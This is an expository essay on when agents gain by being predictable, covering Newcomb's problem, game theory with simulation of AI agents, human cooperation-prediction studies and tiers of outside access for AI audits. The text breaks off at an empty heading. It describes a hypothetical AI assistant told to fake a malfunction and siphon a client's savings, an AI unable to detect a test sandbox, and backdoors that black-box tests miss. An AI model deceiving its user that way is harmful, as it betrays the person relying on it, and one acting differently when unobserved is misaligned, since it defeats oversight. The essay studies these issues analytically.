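# How transparent AI systems really are to inspection, simulation and copying

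## When does an agent gain by visibly lacking options?

An AI system is transparent to the extent that others can find out in advance what it will do. AI systems are software, so a developer can read their code, copy the learned numbers inside them and run the copy through the same test a thousand times, which nobody can do to a person. Some philosophers and computer scientists who write about prediction therefore treat AI systems as nearly ideal subjects for it.

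A predictor-sensitive environment is one in which an agent's payoff depends on what others predict it would do as well as on what it does. (An agent, in the economist's sense, is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a program.) In such an environment, an agent can gain by lacking an option, provided the others know that it lacks it. The economist Thomas Schelling worked this out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, against the backdrop of the nuclear arms race. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on his award, he showed that a party can strengthen its position by "overtly worsening its own options". The worsening has to be overt because a hidden limitation doesn't change what others predict.

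### Why more options normally help

The ordinary view is that an extra option can't hurt, and there is a short proof of it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works with decision trees that have two kinds of branching point. At choice nodes the agent decides. At chance nodes luck decides, with a predetermined probability on each branch. Every path ends in an outcome, and the agent attaches a number to each outcome, its utility. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice node, possibly at random, so each strategy produces a lottery: a probability for each final outcome. If L(t) is the set of lotteries the agent can reach in tree t, and u(l) is the expected utility of lottery l (the average utility, weighted by probability), then the best the agent can get from the tree is

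u(t) = the maximum of u(l) over all l in L(t).

When an agent gains an option, it keeps every strategy it had before, so L(t) can grow but can't shrink, and the maximum over a larger set is never smaller. For example, someone who can choose between a sure 10 and a coin flip for 16 or nothing, worth 8 on average, is in a situation worth 10. Adding a sure 12 raises that value to 12. Adding a sure 3 instead leaves it at 10, because they don't have to take the 3.

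Tarsney builds a definition of power on this. One tree gives an agent at least as much power as another if its set of lotteries includes the other's. Suppose an observer knows nothing about the agent's goals and treats its utilities as random, favouring no outcome in advance and ruling out no pattern except total indifference. The agent is then strictly more likely to pick the tree with the strictly larger set. If the smaller set lies wholly in the interior of the larger, leaving room to improve in every direction, the agent picks the larger with probability 1. Survival is a form of power under this definition, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left. Free information is also a form of power, because an agent can always ignore it. The definition doesn't rank every pair of trees, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking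 of trees by power could predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, dissents even at this stage, pointing out that if "power" means an ability to pursue one's ends that has no drawbacks, then its usefulness follows from the definition, as it would for birthday candles that have no drawbacks. Tarsney quotes the remark and replies that elementary results can still be informative. Gallow also lists two ways in which having more options does harm: choosing takes more deliberation, and other people may resent the agent who has them. A sufficiently detailed tree could include the extra deliberation. Resentment is harder to handle because it depends on how other people respond to the options they see.

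Tarsney's proof relies on a hidden assumption that other people can enter the decision tree only as chance nodes, whose probabilities do not change when the agent gains an option. If having more options makes the neighbours less likely to help, the agent can still use its old strategies, but they no longer lead to the old lotteries, and the best achievable outcome can be worse than before.

### Newcomb's problem, a ride through the desert, and Chicken

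The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets the problem in a facility where a predictor examines each participant. The participant is then offered a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Before the participant starts to deliberate, the predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves it empty if it expects two-boxing. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both yields $1,000 more. Yet with a good predictor, nearly all the participants who leave with a million are one-boxers. Someone who visibly could not carry a second box would do very well, because the predictor would expect them to one-box.

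Parfit's hitchhiker comes from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver stops, and the man, who has no money with him, promises a large reward once he is home. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. He knows he won't pay, and the driver can tell, so the driver leaves him in the desert for the night. Parfit argues that the man could not simply decide to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

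Some invented numbers show where the proof about options fails. Suppose getting home is worth 100 to the man, the reward costs him 10, and a night in the desert is worth 0. If he has to pay, for example because a third party holds the reward and releases it when he arrives, he gets 90. If he can withhold payment, his prospects fall to 0, although the tree with fixed probabilities has them rising to 100.

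In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1, a mutual swerve 0 and a crash −10. If neither driver randomises, there are two stable outcomes. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, so neither knows in advance which role they will have. The blog post *nash equilibrium* (2016), about the film *Dr. Strangelove*, describes the classic way to settle this, which is to rip out the steering wheel and throw it out of the window. The other driver must then choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10, so they swerve.

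Throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken is dangerous because the drivers crash if both do it at once, or if one is looking at the radio and doesn't see the other's wheel fly past. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn compared escalation between states to this game. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, he conceded that people who compete in taking risks may be unlucky.

### Seeing that an option is gone, and predicting that nobody will use it

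A driver in Chicken who has removed his steering wheel needs the other driver to see that it is gone. The other driver doesn't have to know anything about his character, because a car without a steering wheel goes straight whoever sits in it. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Schelling uses the image of a party "burning its ships", which works the same way because anyone can see the ships burn.

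The hitchhiker can still refuse to pay, which is the option that ruins him, so the driver has to work out whether he would pay. Likewise, the agent in Newcomb's problem can still take both boxes. In these cases the other party responds to the agent's policy, which is much harder to observe than a missing steering wheel. A policy is the agent's full rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each situation.

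Another of Parfit's examples, Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, falls between the two. An armed robber threatens a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, and begs the robber to go on. He is still physically able to open the safe, so the option exists, but the robber can see from his behaviour that no threat will make him use it.

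The distinction also changes how the proof fails. Suppose the others look only at the agent's menu M and respond with q(M). The agent gets the best value of V(s, q(M)) over the strategies s that M allows. A longer menu gives the agent more strategies to choose from, which can only help, but it also changes q, which can hurt the agent by any amount. Now suppose the others predict the strategy itself and respond with q(s), so the payoff is V(s, q(s)). An agent that could commit to s permanently would lose nothing from a longer menu, because it could commit to the same s as before. The hitchhiker can't commit, because he chooses again at his front door after the ride, and the driver foresaw that second choice. Tarsney's agent chooses in the same way, by ranking what lies ahead without regard to its past choices. The argument that "nobody has to take the 3" is sound only for an agent that will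 leave the tempting option alone and whose counterparts believe that it will.

If an operator has given a software agent no means of making payments, the agent can't pay a ransom, and anyone able to check its permissions can confirm this. But if the agent can make payments and its developer has trained it never to pay ransoms, a would-be extortionist has to predict what it would do under pressure.

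### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) formalize this dependence on policy in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model for agents that learn by trial and error. It has states, actions, a transition rule for the probability of each next state, a reward rule, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Transitions and rewards in this model depend on the current state and the agent's action, but in a Newcomblike decision process they may also depend directly on the agent's policy π. Two agents can therefore take the same action in the same state and get different results, because one was more likely than the other to do something else.

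Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state and two actions, a₁ for one-boxing and a₂ for two-boxing. Let p be the probability that the policy gives to a₁. With probability p the predictor has filled the opaque box. One-boxing then pays 10, or 0 if the box is empty, while two-boxing pays 15, or 5 if it is empty. So:

- the expected reward of a₁ is 10p;
- the expected reward of a₂ is 15p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 10p;
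- the expected reward of the whole policy is p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Reward for a₁ | Reward for a₂ | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, a₂ beats a₁ by 5. Yet the average rises down the table, and the best policy is never to play a₂. The predictor in this model responds to the policy's probabilities and cannot see the random draw. Whether randomness can protect an agent is a separate question.

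An agent that learns the value of each action from experience tends to miss the best policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent ends up almost always taking whichever action it rates highest, and its ratings are accurate, it can settle only on a policy whose every action is the best one given that policy. In this problem that means always two-boxing, for a reward of 5. Delete a₂ from its list of actions and it earns 10. (An agent that stops exploring early could get stuck on one-boxing, to its own benefit.)

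Self-driving cars are a less fanciful example. Suppose a car picks at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other road users don't know which style it has picked, so they behave the same either way, and careful driving looks well worth the extra minutes. The manufacturer then puts thousands of careful cars on the road. People learn that these cars always give way, and some start cutting them off. Observers have already reported this kind of bullying. Journeys get longer and part of the safety gain disappears. The experiment could not have detected this because it varied the car's driving style but not its reputation. The model requires only that other drivers respond to what they expect, not that they be rational.

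### The quarrel about the choice itself

Philosophers have argued for over half a century about what to do once the boxes are in place. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines an evidential decision theorist as someone who picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility among those who perform a. A causal decision theorist picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to a. With a good predictor, the evidential theorist takes one box and the causal theorist takes two. A 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* found that 39.0% of professional philosophers chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

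Very little of this affects whether an agent gains by having the predictor expect it to one-box. If causal and evidential theorists were offered a pill the day before the examination that turns people into one-boxers, both should take it, since taking it causes the predictor to fill the box. The causal theorist would add that the pill is useless after the examination. Parfit concludes more generally that it can be rational for self-interested people to make themselves disposed to act irrationally. Switching theories doesn't help the hitchhiker, because at his front door he knows that he has had his ride, and keeping the money is better by either standard.

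If the predictor works by running a copy of the participant, the participant may be that copy, and its choice then determines through ordinary causation whether the box is full or empty. Scott Aaronson one-boxes for this reason in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Neal recommends two boxes when the prediction rests on statistics about similar people, but one box when it rests on simulation, assuming the copy cares what happens to the original.

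### What there is to predict in an AI system

Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human participant perfectly. The predictor would need an extremely detailed brain scan, quantum physics forbids an exact duplicate, and a decision might depend on whether a pencil lead breaks. He sees no such obstacle to simulating an AI on a standard digital computer. The predictor can copy the AI's state, run the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial environment, and get a perfect prediction before the original begins to deliberate. The only condition Neal states is that the AI receives no outside input, such as live video. Bell and colleagues assume, more modestly, that an AI can at least act pseudo-randomly, but that anyone who knows its source code may be able to predict the probabilities with which it acts.

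Those passages assume the premise under test, that others can predict AI systems well enough for predictor-sensitive environments to matter to those systems. The accuracy required depends on the stakes and on the resources prediction requires. What a predictor would have to predict about current AI systems depends on how those systems work.

A language model is a neural network that continues text. The software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of arithmetic. The fixed numbers that the arithmetic uses, which training has set, are the weights; the intermediate results for one particular input are the activations. At the end the network produces a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

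probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. If there are only two candidate tokens, scored 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1 and about 88% at 0.5. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. A long answer takes thousands of such draws, and an early one can affect all the later ones.

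This arrangement only produces text. Tarsney describes how developers turn it into a "language agent": a user states an objective, the model writes a plan, and other software carries out the plan and feeds the results back. That software gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and executes any output in an agreed format as a command. It may also keep notes as a memory and put them back into the input later. The agent's state is everything besides the weights that affects its next action: the prompt, the memory, the tools, the permissions, and the random seed that fixes the draws. Two agents with identical weights can therefore have quite different policies. A supplier who wants to know whether a company's purchasing agent would accept a higher price may not be able to tell from the weights alone, because the company may have written a spending limit into the prompt.

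The supplier could try to predict what price the purchasing agent would accept by inspecting it or simulating it. Inspection means examining the code, weights, activations or written reasoning to learn what the system will do. Simulation means running a copy in the real situation, or an imitation of it, and observing what it does. Copying means duplicating the weights and, where needed, the surrounding software and current state. Copying yields no prediction by itself. The supplier still has to run the copy, which requires the right prompt and a convincing imitation of the negotiation, or inspect it, which requires some way to work out from billions of numbers whether the agent would accept a given price.

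## How accurate and how cheap must prediction be?

Anyone who predicts an agent will sometimes be wrong, yet it can still pay the agent to be the kind that forgoes an option. Suppose others give a reward worth R to every agent they expect to forgo the option, and the option adds g for an agent that takes it. Agents that would forgo it get the reward with probability t. Agents that would take it get the reward by mistake, with probability f. The average payoffs are:

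- tR for an agent that would forgo the option;
- fR + g for an agent that would take it.

The disposition to forgo therefore pays when

t − f > g/R.

If the predictor is right with the same probability p about both kinds of agent, then t = p and f = 1 − p, and the condition becomes

p > 1/2 + g/(2R).

In Newcomb's problem, g is $1,000 and R is $1 million, so the predictor has to be right more than 50.05% of the time. If g were $800,000, or 0.8R, it would have to be right more than 90% of the time. If g is at least as large as R, even a perfect predictor gives no reason to forgo the option.

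A predictor's overall accuracy can mislead, because only the difference between t and f matters. If nine in ten participants would one-box anyway, a predictor that always expects one-boxing is right 90% of the time. But it fills the box for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, so t and f both equal 1 and nobody gains by being a one-boxer.

The threshold is slightly different for Parfit's hitchhiker, who chooses whether to pay only if he has been given the ride. If the ride is worth 100 and the payment is 10, a man who would pay averages 90t and a man who wouldn't averages 100f. If the driver predicts both types with the same accuracy p, the man who would pay does better when p exceeds 100/190, or about 52.6%, compared with 55% under the first formula.

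All these thresholds concern one yes-or-no fact about the agent's policy, which can be easy to predict even when nearly everything else about the agent's behaviour is not. A language model negotiating over a ransom may word its refusal differently every time, but a predictor that nearly always got the exact message wrong could still correctly predict every refusal. Neal's doubts about simulating a human participant perfectly are serious for a predictor that has to foresee every movement, but they matter much less for one that only has to beat 50.05% accuracy on a yes-or-no question.

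### When prediction costs money

The predictor in Newcomb's problem examines every participant, but a predictor with interests of its own will do so only if the prediction is worth the resources it takes. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to defect by faking a malfunction and siphoning off all $150,000. To win Alice's trust, Bobble shares part of the AI's source code. For $7,000, she can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and learn what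 it will do. The AI either can't tell that it is in the sandbox or can't act on that knowledge.

The table gives Alice's payoff and then Bobble's, in thousands of dollars. If Alice simulates, she trusts the AI when the test shows cooperation and walks out when it shows defection.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
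| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own). Trusting Bobble gains Alice 25 if Bobble cooperates and loses her 100 if Bobble defects, so she needs at least an 80% chance of cooperation before she trusts. But if there is any chance that she will trust, Bobble does better by defecting and getting 150 instead of 25.

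Full cooperation, with Alice always simulating and Bobble never defecting, is unstable. If Bobble never defects, Alice gets 18 by simulating and 25 by trusting blindly, so she stops simulating. Bobble can then defect and collect 150, which gives Alice a reason to simulate again. Cooperation can be part of an equilibrium only if both players randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent.

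Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice averages 25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates. The two averages are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. Let s be the probability that Alice simulates. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and averages 150(1 − s) by defecting. These payoffs are equal when s = 5/6, so Alice simulates five times in six.

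Alice then averages $25,000 × 0.93 − $7,000 = $16,250, and Bobble averages $25,000. Without simulation, both got nothing. Alice loses her savings in 7% × 1/6 of cases, or about 1.2%.

A cheaper test would make Bobble defect less, but it would not make Alice test more often, because her five-in-six rate of testing depends only on Bobble's payoffs. At a price of $1,000, Bobble defects 1% of the time and Alice gains $23,750 on average. At $20,000 her average gain is zero, and above that price she never tests. In general, if an honest partner brings her a gain v and a dishonest one a loss l, the highest price at which testing can support trust is vl/(v + l). This limit is lower for smaller deals. If Alice had only $10,000 to invest and everything else except the programmer's fee shrank in proportion, her limit would be $2,000, which is less than the fee.

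A cheap test doesn't guarantee a deal either. For every price between zero and $20,000, Kovařík and colleagues also find equilibria in which Alice walks out without using the test. At a price of $7,000, she walks out if she thinks the chance of cooperation is below 28%, because her expected gain from testing is then less than 28% of $25,000, which is $7,000. Bobble then has no customer and nothing to gain by cooperating. These equilibria disappear only if someone pays Alice to use the test.

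The favourable result also holds for many other games in which lack of trust is the only obstacle to a better outcome for both sides. In these games, if the simulated player could publicly commit to a single action, its best choice would leave both sides strictly better off than any equilibrium without simulation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, barring certain ties, if simulation uses few enough resources, it creates a new equilibrium that is better for both sides than all the old ones.

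Kovařík and colleagues assume pure-strategy simulation, meaning that the test reveals the exact action the AI will take, including the result of any random draws. (A test that reveals only probabilities is a separate case.) They also assume that the test is never wrong. The arithmetic extends easily to a test that is right with probability p whichever instruction Bobble has given. Even if Alice tests every time, a cooperating Bobble now averages 25p and a defecting one 150(1 − p). Defection is the better choice unless p is at least 6/7, or about 85.7%. Above that level a deal is possible, on worse terms than with a perfect test. With the price still at $7,000:

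| Accuracy of the test | Alice tests | Bobble defects | Alice's average ($000) | Bobble's average ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 7.0% | 16.25 | 25.00 |
| 95% | 88% | 8.6% | 14.29 | 23.89 |
| 90% | 94% | 10.3% | 12.16 | 22.64 |
| 85% | no deal | no deal | 0 | 0 |

When accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, Alice loses about a quarter of her gain, and at 85% both sides lose all of theirs. Bobble needs a far more accurate predictor than the hitchhiker does because it gets six times as much by cheating a customer who trusts it as by serving her.

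### Games in which prediction helps one side or neither

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. One of the paper's examples is a guessing game in which each player picks a whole number between 1 and N. The simulator wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. With N = 10, the simulator loses nine times in ten without simulation but always wins if simulation is free and perfect.

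Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it. In the paper's commitment game, the simulator chooses Up or Down and the other player chooses Left or Right. Left is better for the other player whatever the simulator does, so the simulator expects Left and answers with Down. The simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1. If the simulator can see the other player's choice in advance, the other player can choose Right, knowing that the simulator's best answer is Up. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2. If simulation is free, both equilibria exist, though small mistakes can upset the old one. If simulation is subsidised, only the new one remains.

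In Chicken, too, a driver can benefit from having their mind read. An opponent who sees that the driver is going straight has to swerve. The driver gets the same advantage as if their steering wheel were missing, but can still steer.

Easy simulation hurts both sides if their cooperation depends on privacy. In another of the paper's examples, one person invites another to join a startup. If the second accepts, the business succeeds and is worth 100 to each. The second then puts the profit in an account with a four-letter password, which the first can try to guess. A correct guess raises the first partner's payoff to 200 and lowers the second's to −10, while a wrong guess sends the first partner to jail, for a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so the first partner doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. But if the first partner can easily simulate the second's choice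 of password, stealing the profit becomes the best move. The second partner foresees this and turns down the invitation.

The thief in this game needs a full prediction. He has to be about 92% sure of the exact password before a guess is worth the risk of jail, and a reliable yes-or-no forecast of the partner's honesty would not help him. A test that revealed only whether a partner would cheat would leave this business intact and still help Alice.

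There are also games in which both players do best when simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a moderate amount. Kovařík and colleagues describe one that is unfair to the simulator if nobody simulates and unfair to the other player if the simulator always does. Either player can opt out, so they make a deal only if the reduction leads the simulator to simulate sometimes but not always. The researchers also prove that there is probably no fast general method for telling whether adding simulation to a game creates an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium without it.

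### How well people predict strangers

The thresholds apply to any agent that others can predict, human or AI. In 1993, the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the classic experiment on predicting people. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect.

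Frank and his colleagues put 99 people who had not met before into groups of three and let them talk for 30 minutes. Everyone knew that they would then play a game in which each player could cooperate or defect, so those who meant to defect had a reason to seem trustworthy. Two players who both cooperated got $2 each, and two who both defected got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Each person played against the other two and predicted what each would do, and the 198 predictions were more accurate than chance. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes the experiment's design and compares it with five later studies.

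Two other teams replicated the result with ten-minute conversations. Sparks and colleagues added three more studies. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that someone predicts cooperation when facing a cooperator divided by the odds that they predict it when facing a defector. A ratio of 1 means the predictions carry no information. Their first study, with 60 students, found a ratio of 0.90, and so no sign of predictive ability. The second found 2.19 and the third 4.00. Pooling all six studies gives 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. The studies differ by more than chance would explain, so the pooled figure averages over real differences between settings.

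If people were equally accurate about cooperators and defectors, an accuracy of p would give an odds ratio of (p/(1 − p))². A ratio of 2.19 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%, and the interval runs from about 54% to 65%. The gap between t and f is about 0.19, so prediction this accurate makes it worthwhile to forgo an option worth up to roughly a fifth of the reward. This overstates the gap, because participants tended to predict cooperation too often, and any such bias narrows the gap for a given odds ratio.

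Sixty per cent accuracy is more than enough for Newcomb's problem and enough for the hitchhiker, but too low for the game that Frank and his colleagues used. In that game, defecting adds $1 (g) whatever the partner does, and a partner's cooperation is worth $2 (R), so g/R is one half. If players cooperated with exactly those they expected to cooperate, their predictions would have to be 75% accurate before a cooperative disposition earned as much as a defecting one. Many of the participants cooperated anyway, so being predictable can't be their only reason.

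The ability may also depend on knowing what to detect. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes without telling them that a game would follow. Each student then decided, for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or hand it over, in which case the experimenters doubled it. Afterwards the students guessed what the others had done to them and earned $1 for each correct guess. They got 109 of 206 right, compared with the 108.1 expected by chance.

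The students mostly assumed that others would do as they did, and 87% of the guesses matched the guesser's own decision towards the same person. Guessing "cooperate" every time would have been right about 66% of the time, because that was the actual rate of cooperation. This would have been more accurate than the students' guesses, but no better at telling cooperators and defectors apart.

Manson and colleagues point out that when people are told about a game and discuss it beforehand, predicting their behavior becomes a matter of detecting lies, which may be easier than detecting selfishness from small talk. The driver in Parfit's desert has the easier task because he hears an explicit promise. Someone predicting how a stranger would behave in a situation neither has mentioned is closer to the position of Manson's students.

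In two sets of experiments, people did worse than chance at choosing cooperative partners. Myagkov and Orbell, in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, seated fourteen students at a time in view of one another. The students first played five games with random, unidentified partners, which showed how cooperative each student was. In later games they could choose whom to play. Cooperators were better partners, but students who had never cooperated in the first five games had more than one person choose them in 18% of cases, compared with 12% for the most cooperative students. In the second set of experiments, the figures were 22% and 3%.

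In the formula, f was larger than t, so a cooperative disposition cost these students money and also made them less popular. But the most cooperative groups had only 13 and 14 members, too few to show that people in general prefer cheats. The researchers had expected no relation, and ran the second set because the first had surprised them.

### What a copy adds

If people can already predict each other with 60% accuracy in favourable conditions, a copy of an agent adds little when the temptation is small. It could matter a great deal when the temptation is worth between a fifth of the reward and all of it. Bobble's AI is in a similar range, since a test with 90% accuracy could support a deal but an interviewer with 60% accuracy could not.

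People rarely rely on first impressions for dealings of that kind. Myagkov and Orbell list the usual substitutes, including repeated dealings, gossip, and the ability to punish those who cheat. Many of these would also work for AI agents or the companies that run them. Copying compares best with these substitutes in a single large transaction between strangers who have no court to appeal to. Alice's situation fits that description better than most commerce does.

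Copying also makes a test easier to repeat. Suppose that a single test is right 60% of the time and that its errors are independent. A majority vote over about thirty tests would then exceed the 85.7% accuracy that Alice needs. Thirty people could in principle interview a human candidate and vote in the same way, but this would take thirty times the effort, and the candidate would remember the earlier interviews, whereas every run of a copy can start from the same state. But repetition removes only the errors that vary from run to run. If the mock negotiation differs from the real one in some way that changes the agent's behaviour, all thirty runs will give the same wrong answer.

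The price matters as much as the accuracy. Most of Alice's $7,000 presumably pays for the programmer's time setting up the test, so a second customer who used the same set-up would pay far less. If a hundred customers split the bill, each would pay $70, and a test could be worthwhile for deals worth a few hundred dollars. But they would all have to be dealing with the same agent in the same state, and a company that knew about the shared test could prevent this by giving its agent a different prompt for each customer.

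A copy may also reveal more than the other party needs. Half an hour of conversation gives a weak hint about whether someone will cheat, but none about the password they will choose. An exact simulation of an AI could reveal both, so the AI's owner might refuse to share the code even when the AI would have cooperated.

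## Who can obtain a copy of an AI system?

Alice can test Bobble's AI only because Bobble wants her money and shares the code. Most people who want to predict an AI system get no such offer, and few ever get a copy. How much they can find out depends on the access that the system's owner chooses, or is legally required, to give them.

### From a chat window to the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight or activation would change the output. It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it further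 on their own data. "Outside-the-box" access covers material about how the developer made and uses the system, such as source code, training data and internal test results.

Only unrestricted white-box access lets someone copy the weights. A developer can allow most of the same analysis without that risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting auditors run their programs there.

The labels vary somewhat between papers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for auditors who can run anything they like on the model. For a predictor, it is more useful to ask what each kind of access makes possible.

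| Access | What the predictor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Replies from a finished product | A few tests by hand |
| API (a channel through which software sends requests) | Replies to automated requests | Thousands of tests, with the predictor's own instructions |
| Token probabilities | The odds of each possible next token | The chance of a one-word answer, from a single run |
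| Fine-tuning | A version with extra training | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out |
| Full weights | A copy to keep, run and alter | Unlimited private tests, and a view of the activations |
| Training data, logs and internal tests | Records of how the system came about and what it has done | Its behaviour in earlier real cases |

Suppose a supplier wants to know how often a purchasing agent would accept a certain price, and the true figure is 90%. Estimating it to within three percentage points takes about 400 test runs, which is tedious in a chat window but easy through an API. If the agent answers yes or no immediately, the supplier can read the figure from the token probabilities in a single run. If the agent reasons at length first, the probability of a yes depends on the reasoning it happened to write in that run, so the supplier still needs repeated runs.

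Rare behaviour is harder to find. An agent that cheats in one negotiation in 1,000 will pass 100 independent tests about 90% of the time, and a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. Even a million runs won't reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches the model to different behaviour, if none of them contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues cite such cases as evidence that black-box testing is unreliable.

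*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is an advantage for a predictor, who cares about what the system will do and only indirectly about what is inside it. But the results reflect that behavior only if the system tested is the one in use. Auditors often get a different version, such as one without safety training, because they want to know the worst the model could do.

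### What auditors have received since 2024

As far as Casper and colleagues could tell from public information in January 2024, outside auditors of leading proprietary models had black-box access and some summary documents. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators sometimes got more access, including to the model's written reasoning, but seldom had much time. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals at that time as highly limited and at the developer's discretion.

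Outside access to AI systems widened during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR what it calls employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors.

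METR still can't see customer data or the model's architecture. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes the architecture in its definition of white-box access, so even METR's access doesn't meet that definition. Without customer data, METR also can't check how the models behaved when customers used them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which reviews the risk of chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

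### The developer and the company that deploys the model

A developer has every kind of access to its own model. It can rerun the model from the same state as often as it likes, read the activations and consult years of test results. But it may not have access to the rest of a customer's system. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a model as the trained network and a system as an application built on that model, with its own data, filters and settings, so one model can be used in many systems.

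Someone who copies a model's weights and the code that runs them can compute the model's response to any input. Given the same text, the copy and the original compute the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences. But the copy doesn't include the agent's memory, tools, permissions or system prompt. The system prompt is the standing instruction that the deploying company puts before every request, and it may contain the purchasing agent's spending limit. Charnock and colleagues note that the software around a model can change its performance significantly while the model stays the same.

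Private fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so a supplier who downloads the public version has only an earlier version of the agent. Adding the right prompt won't turn it into a copy.

A company that deploys an AI system knows the prompt, the tools and the fine-tuning data. If it rents a closed model, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and the company sees the inputs, the outputs and whatever else the developer chooses to show. If it uses an open-weight model, which anyone may download, it can have a copy of the whole system.

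Many companies now use open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a report on the subject that the Republican chairmen of two US House committees released in November. In August 2026, 60% of the American token requests that passed through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairmen point out that OpenRouter's data exclude companies that run open models on their own machines, but the data also exclude companies that buy directly from a closed developer, so the share for the whole economy could be higher or lower.

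Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models, since American ones can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb also told the committees that proprietary models were less flexible.

DoorDash, a delivery firm and one of the three companies that the committees examined, said that it treats its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping guardrails. It could test its open models as often as it liked, but it still prefers to limit what they can do. In practice, removing an agent's options seems safer than relying on predictions of its policy, even for someone who holds a copy of the agent.

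### Government evaluators

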